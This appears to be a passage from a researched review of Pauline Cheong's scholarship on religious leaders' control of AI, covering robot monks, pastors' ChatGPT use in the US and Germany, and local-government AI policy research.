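Cheong's other new case is a "nano-chapel" that opened in Poland in October 2024. Parishioners can use an app to unlock the door outside service hours, turn on the lights and order a coffee. A ChatGPT-based guide at the lectern reads from the Bible, recites prayers and answers questions about faith. Father Radek Rakowski conceived the chapel and helped train the guide on the Bible, the Catechism and other Church documents, which took a year.

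Cheong rightly stresses how much the system depends on the priest's work. But once it is running, parishioners can ask it questions at midnight that they might otherwise have saved for the priest. Fewer people may then bring him questions, even though he keeps his post and controls the machine. Checking this would require counting the questions clergy receive before and after such a system launches, and Cheong gives no such figures.

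### How well the claim holds up

Nearly all of Cheong's detailed evidence about robots comes from one temple with an unusually enthusiastic abbot. Longquan's monks invented the character, helped to build the machine and supplied its answers, so their control over it is unsurprising. Clergy control is much harder to show when a believer asks an ordinary chatbot a religious question at home, because no priest chose its training data or wrote replies that direct the believer back to the temple.

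Xuecheng stepped down in August 2018, two months after Cheong's visit, following accusations of sexual misconduct and corruption. At the end of the 2021 article, Cheong treats his fall as a sign that leaders have to keep renewing their authority through communication. She also notes that his teachings, which the robot had helped to spread, remained in the Xian'er cartoons.

Xuecheng's departure also created a test of invocation. The best evidence comes from Travagnin's (2020) *From Online Buddha Halls to Robot-Monks*, which followed Xian'er until June 2019. She found that WeChat users thought of the character as independent of the monastery. When a vegetarian restaurant near Longquan removed Xian'er from its name and walls, customers complained about losing the robot monk, but none mentioned Xuecheng or Longquan. Travagnin suggests that fans may never have connected Xian'er with Xuecheng,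 because the abbot's name does not appear in the comics.

Much of the public apparently did not know whom the robot was quoting, although the volunteers who prepared its answers did. This is a problem for Cheong's account, since quoting a leader adds to that leader's authority only if listeners know who is being quoted.

Other details in Travagnin's study support Cheong's account. Xuecheng kept firm control of technology, promoting robots and blogs to the public while allowing only a few of his own monks to use mobile phones. The monks also told Travagnin that robots could not replace them, because robots have no consciousness. But on her last visit, the newest version of Xian'er would not dance or walk in a circle when asked, and replied by asking why it should. Its designers presumably intended this, so the temple had not lost control, but the robot was less deferential than the one Cheong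 described.

The Longquan evidence is also dated. In 2021 Cheong judged that fears for clergy jobs appeared unwarranted "at this point", partly because Xian'er conversed so badly. That reason no longer holds, because chatbots such as Cathy converse much better. Of her arguments from Longquan, only the one about control still counts against replacement, since it does not depend on how well a robot converses.

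Experiments give a different reason to doubt that robots will replace clergy. In *Exposure to Robot Preachers Undermines Religious Commitment*, Joshua Conrad Jackson and colleagues (2023) compared people who heard sermons from robots with people who heard human preachers, at Kodai-ji and at a Taoist temple in Singapore. Those who heard robots found the preachers less credible and were less religiously committed afterwards, which fits Fleming's point about passengers and pilotless aircraft. However, they also found the temples that used robots less credible, so a head priest who endorses a robot may lose some of the authority that Cheong expects such endorsements to protect.

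Newer robot monks have revived the question. NUS's *Why Robot Monks Cannot Replace Human Faith* (2026) describes Buddharoid, which Kyoto University designed to deliver Buddhist teachings, and Gabi, reportedly the first robot in South Korea to receive formal ordination as a monk. In it, the historian Jack Meng-Tat Chia argues that such machines cannot replace religion because they are not sentient, cannot undergo experiences such as grief or repentance, and cannot genuinely care for anyone. This objection would apply to a robot that conversed perfectly as much as to Xian'er. Cheong's objection is about who is in charge of the robots, so it depends on what religious institutions choose to do.

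The case of Gabi shows why that difference matters. If the reports are right, a religious body decided the robot's status, much as Cheong would predict. But it made Gabi a monk, whereas Longquan's monks had kept their robot as an assistant. Clergy who control robots can also choose to give them clerical work.

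## Studies of pastors and city governments using AI

Since 2023, Cheong and her doctoral student Liming Liu have studied how church leaders use AI tools like ChatGPT. Over roughly the same period, Cheong has worked with a larger team on AI in city governments. Both projects concern AI value alignment, or making AI systems, or their use, fit stated human values. Cheong and Liu ask whose values should come first and who should decide.

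### Alignment as a question about organisations

AI developers usually treat alignment as a property of a model. For example, they train the model to be honest or to refuse to help with a crime, then test whether it behaves that way. Cheong and Liu are more interested in how an organisation uses a model, so for them the same model can fit one church's values and clash with another's. A congregation that expects a sermon to come from its pastor's own prayer and study may object to one that ChatGPT wrote, even if it is accurate.

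The two kinds of alignment are related, because a church that uses a commercial model inherits many of the developer's choices. A pastor can decide whether to ask ChatGPT about a difficult passage of Scripture, but has much less influence over the interpretation it gives.

Cheong and Liu study the organisational kind using institutional logics, the shared values and rules by which members of an institution judge what is appropriate. Most institutions have more than one. American churches compete for members, so a pastor may judge a new tool by its effect on efficiency and growth, which is a market logic, as well as by its religious purpose. AI adds what the media scholar Mark Andrejevic calls a logic of pre-emption, in which automated decisions displace human judgement. When logics conflict, leaders can replace one with another, use each in a different area of work, or rank one above the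 rest.

### What American pastors reported

For *Faithful Innovation* (2025), Cheong and Liu interviewed 25 leaders from 21 Christian organisations in one Southwestern US state between October 2023 and April 2024. The leaders, 22 men and three women, were all Protestants and included lead pastors, youth leaders and technology directors. The interviews lasted 31 to 75 minutes and covered the leaders' everyday use of technology, views of AI and expectations for its future in the church. Cheong and Liu then marked recurring ideas in the transcripts and grouped them into themes.

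Sixty-eight per cent of the leaders used ChatGPT. It helped them prepare sermons, caption videos, make images and schedule tasks. A few used other writing tools, such as Claude and Grammarly, or voice assistants such as Alexa. One used Waymo's driverless cars to bring people to services.

More than half of the leaders judged AI by the church's mission of spreading the Christian message and transforming lives. Cheong and Liu call this a "supraordinate" logic, one that ranks above all the others. Pastor B, 43, compared churches with carmakers, which had replaced workers with robots because robots were cheaper in the long run. He accepted that a church might save money in the same way, but said this would not make it the right decision, because a church exists to care for people and introduce them to God. His example was hypothetical, so it does not show whether he would keep to this principle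 when money was short.

Cheong and Liu also found that pastors put community ahead of efficiency. Pastor SA, 36, who coordinates youth services at a megachurch, said ChatGPT could draft an email in 30 seconds that would otherwise take her two hours. She wanted to spend the time saved on phone calls and on the many families her church serves. According to Cheong's essay for the Social Science Research Council, the developers of Cathy, the Episcopal chatbot, planned for scenarios that included a priest who wants to prepare services faster and spend more time with parishioners.

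But efficiency and community do not conflict in SA's case, because the time she saves allows her to make the calls. A harder test would be a tool that saved time but weakened relationships. The leaders' marketing is also hard to classify. Pastor MA, 44, used AI to learn about new neighbourhoods for his church's marketing campaigns, and the church studies who lives within ten miles of its buildings. Another pastor's church has a brand guide that sets the colours, graphics and livestream standards for every campus. Cheong and Liu see such work as serving community solidarity, but a business would do much the same to find customers, and a pastor's description of the motive does not establish which logic came first.

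The third finding is that leaders kept human judgement above automation. In interviews, Pastor KA, 33, said she writes her own sermon, then asks ChatGPT what its main point is and whether she has missed anything, and compares the answer with what she meant to say. Pastor GK, 34, uses AI for sermon titles and for an image for the summer calendar, but does not let it write sermon content. Pastor CH, 28, said that his church's website chatbot met little resistance because people could still telephone.

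Cheong and Liu draw a moderately hopeful conclusion about human agency and dignity from these accounts. They argue that pastors fit AI into their existing authority, and cite this as further support for Cheong's idea of bounded religious automation.

In their companion paper, *Generative artificial intelligence and collaboration*, Cheong and Liu (2025) found that American pastors regard generative AI as an idea generator, research assistant, translator and co-author. One pastor in *Faithful Innovation* uses it in the first of these roles, asking every week for five discussion questions for a Bible study group. Co-authorship goes much further than the help Pastor GK accepts and is closer to the automated sermon writing that William Young predicted, so the limit on using AI for sermons looks less firm in this paper.

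The pastors in the companion paper worried that AI-generated material might not be authentic or spiritually deep enough. They also lacked the time and resources to meet their congregations' needs. Pastors with the least time have the most reason to let ChatGPT write more, despite these worries.

### How far the hopeful conclusion goes

Leaders chose what to say about themselves in the interviews, and a pastor who had copied a whole sermon from ChatGPT would have good reason not to mention it. Cheong and Liu recommend that later researchers watch pastors at work and interview a larger and more varied group.

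The researchers chose people with relevant experience of digital technology and AI, and found some through personal contacts and referrals from other interviewees. The 68 per cent figure therefore cannot be used to estimate how many American pastors use ChatGPT. Nine of the 21 organisations were megachurches and only one was small. A megachurch may have a communications team to check what it publishes, while the pastor of a small church often has nobody to share the work with. The interviews ended in April 2024, and chatbots have improved greatly since then, which weakens some of the pastors' reasons for caution, such as obvious glitches in AI-generated text.

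Cheong and Liu also left a larger gap by not interviewing worshippers, who can consult ChatGPT at home whatever rules their pastor follows. In an essay for the same Social Science Research Council forum as Cheong's, Philip Butler explores how generative AI could act as a spiritual companion. The American interviews therefore support a claim about how some leaders govern their own use of AI, but not a broader one about how religious communities govern AI.

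### Church leaders in Germany and elsewhere

Cheong started the interview project with Ilona Nord, a theologian at the University of Würzburg, whose team carried out the German part. *A Lack of Agency* (Nord and Schleier, 2025) reports on 23 interviews with Protestant and Catholic leaders and experts, conducted from January to March 2024. All considered themselves closely involved with digitalisation, yet a clear majority wanted to limit AI to administrative work. One pastor ruled out both preaching and pastoral care, saying he could not imagine a robot folding its hands and praying for him, while another thought a robot might hand out hymnbooks.

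Nord and Schleier use "lack of agency" to mean that the leaders had little ability or willingness to shape how the church uses AI. The interviewees called for ethical guidelines but neither offered to write them nor said who should. Hostility to AI does not seem to be the reason, since Nord and Schleier's sentiment analysis, in which software counts and weights positive and negative words, rated the leaders' language about AI as mostly neutral to positive.

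Nord and Schleier suggest several other explanations. The leaders had little experience with AI at work and may have lacked a mandate to develop church projects that use it. Some theological traditions also keep a critical distance from modern technology. German Protestants also value the "priesthood of all believers", the idea that every Christian has direct access to God. Nord and Schleier argue that this encourages egalitarian churches in which anyone who wants to lead must first justify doing so.

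The American and German studies differ in more than country, so they don't establish that American pastors take charge of AI while German ones wait. The German researchers brought up BlessU-2, a robot that gives blessings, as an example to discuss. People who have just been asked about it will probably sound warier than people describing how they write emails. The German group also included teachers, researchers and media officers, who have less reason than pastors to try AI for sermons.

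The researchers also interpret similar behaviour differently. Leaders in both countries accepted AI for routine tasks but wanted people to keep control of the core of ministry. Cheong and Liu describe this as pastors exercising their authority over AI, whereas Nord and Schleier treat much the same caution as a failure to shape AI. The most convincing difference between the two groups of leaders is that many of the Americans used ChatGPT in their ordinary work, while the Germans rarely spoke about AI from experience at work.

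In 2024 Barna Group, which surveys American Christians, found that 78 per cent of pastors were comfortable using AI to help with marketing and 58 per cent with communication, according to Sojourners' *Black Pastors Discuss the Promises and Perils of AI in Church*. The gap is consistent with Cheong and Liu's interviews, in which interviewees were more protective of their own words than of publicity. Pastors who are comfortable with these uses may not have adopted them.

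*Hong Kong Christian Communities and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a conference paper, describes Christians in Hong Kong who took up AI relatively early. They regard AI tools as necessary aids for grassroots religious activities but worry about security and privacy. They also ask who has the power to control the narratives that generative AI offers.

### Agency and conflicting values

In *Dynamics of Innovation and Tradition, Disruption and Continuity*, an editorial introducing nine articles in a special issue of the journal *Religions*, Cheong and Nord (2026) compare the American and German interviews with a third set from Switzerland. Swiss leaders wanted to use digital platforms to meet people where they are but, like the Germans, saw online activity as a supplement to in-person church life.

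In the editorial, Cheong and Nord propose broadening the idea of agency beyond an individual's power to act, to include what a church does through its structures and what people do in teams and through their presence in the media. They also regard agency as shared between people and machines, and as something leaders keep negotiating. The idea of shared agency describes Pastor KA's sermons well, because she writes the text, gets comments on it from ChatGPT, and decides what to do with them. It is less useful when a sermon contains a serious error, because it does not settle who is responsible, which the congregation will want to know.

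Some of the other articles are less encouraging about how institutions use their control. Researchers studying the Catholic Church in Italy found a "rubber band effect", in which parishes expanded their digital work during the pandemic and then let it shrink. Many priests had left this work to lay volunteers, who often repeated the clergy's decisions instead of opening up discussion. Another group found that anonymous Islamic websites and social media pages in Spanish presented largely Sunni views as universal religious truth. Cheong and Nord see a similar risk in generative AI, whose answers can seem neutral and credible even though the beliefs that shaped them are hidden.

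The special issue also has a quantitative study of believers in Malta and Denmark. Prayer without digital media, such as personal prayer or attending Mass, predicted whether people took part in civic life, but prayer through apps and podcasts did not. The result supports leaders who insist on meeting in person, although people who go to Mass may already be more inclined to join group activities.

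Cheong and Nord argue that ethics should be a continuing process of reflection and dialogue, because fixed rules cannot cover every case that religious leaders have to interpret. They acknowledge that general principles such as human dignity may clash with particular traditions like a male-only priesthood.

This clash is a serious problem for the idea of aligning AI with an institution's values. A church that ordains only men could instruct its chatbot to discourage women from seeking ordination. The chatbot would be well aligned with the church, but many women in the congregation might still think it unjust. Cheong and Nord call for governance and ethical frameworks that make sense to religious communities, but they do not say which side should give way. *Faithful Innovation* offers little help with this question, since only three of its 25 interviewees were women.

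### Connected devices and local government

Part of Cheong's research on cities concerns the Internet of Things, everyday objects with sensors that collect and send data. Her Arizona State University curriculum vitae lists a 2022 article with Nyaupane on how students imagine a "smart" campus and the tensions they feel over its use of data. In a 2023 article, her Arizona State colleague Karen Mossberger, with Cheong and two others, examined whether the public good affects people's attitudes to sharing data from connected devices. In 2022 and 2023, Cheong also returned to her early interest in unequal access as a co-investigator on a digital equity project for Tempe, Arizona.

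Most of her work on city AI is part of an Australian Research Council project that runs from 2022 to 2026, led by Tan Yigitcanlar of Queensland University of Technology (QUT). Cheong is one of seven chief investigators. QUT's *Responsible Urban Innovation with Artificial Intelligence Systems for Local Governments* describes the project's aim as producing guidelines for Australian councils, and lists alignment with societal values, acceptability, accessibility, trustworthiness and sound governance among the core values of responsible AI.

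In December 2024, Cheong, Yigitcanlar, Corchado Rodriguez and colleagues argued in *Local governments are using AI without clear rules or policies* that other councils are taking risks similar to Rotterdam's. In 2017, Rotterdam began using an AI system to estimate how likely welfare recipients were to commit fraud. The system tended to label young mothers who spoke poor Dutch as high risk, and the city suspended it in 2021 after an external ethics review. The team had found 262 uses of AI in 170 local governments around the world. Only 26 of those governments had published an AI policy by May 2023.

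Yigitcanlar and colleagues also surveyed residents of Australia, Spain and the United States. More than 75 per cent knew about AI technologies in general, but about half did not know that their local governments were using AI. Around 68 per cent did not know that local governments have, or could have, policies on it. The researchers call this a striking lack of awareness, though it is less surprising given that most of the councils they studied had not published an AI policy.

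In later papers, the team tried to explain public attitudes and councils' decisions. In a 2025 article in *Government Information Quarterly*, Anne David, Yigitcanlar, Cheong and five others studied public perceptions of responsible AI in several countries. They used the theory of planned behaviour, which explains people's intentions by their attitude to an action, what they think others expect of them, and how able they feel to carry it out. Researchers can use it to distinguish residents who dislike the idea of AI in council services from those who like it but doubt that they could use it.

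An August 2026 article in *Cities* examines the city governments themselves, in Australia, Hong Kong, Saudi Arabia, Spain and the United States. It uses a "configurational" approach, which looks for combinations of conditions that lead to an outcome and allows for more than one such combination. For example, a rich city with few technical staff might adopt AI differently from a poorer city with many. This approach fits Cheong's view that a technology's effects depend on its surroundings, although she may not have chosen it. She is fifth of eight authors on the 2025 article and sixth of seven on the 2026 one, and according to her curriculum vitae, the order of authors normally reflects how much each contributed.

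Yigitcanlar and four Queensland colleagues summarise the project's wider findings in IDM's *Local governments are using AI more and more*. In all five places, trust affected how people perceived the risks of local governments using AI. Expectations of responsible AI varied from place to place, and councils were adopting AI faster than they were developing rules for it. The researchers recommend clear accountability, human review of decisions where appropriate, and a meaningful role for residents in shaping how councils use AI. The last recommendation would give the people affected a say in which values come first, a choice that belongs largely to the pastors in *Faithful Innovation*.

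One of their examples closely resembles Pastor SA's use of ChatGPT. A London council's AI tool cuts the time social workers spend writing case notes and assessments by up to 60 per cent. The council kept privacy safeguards, consent and human review. SA also reviews her drafts, but Cheong and Liu do not report whether recipients of her emails know that ChatGPT helped write them.
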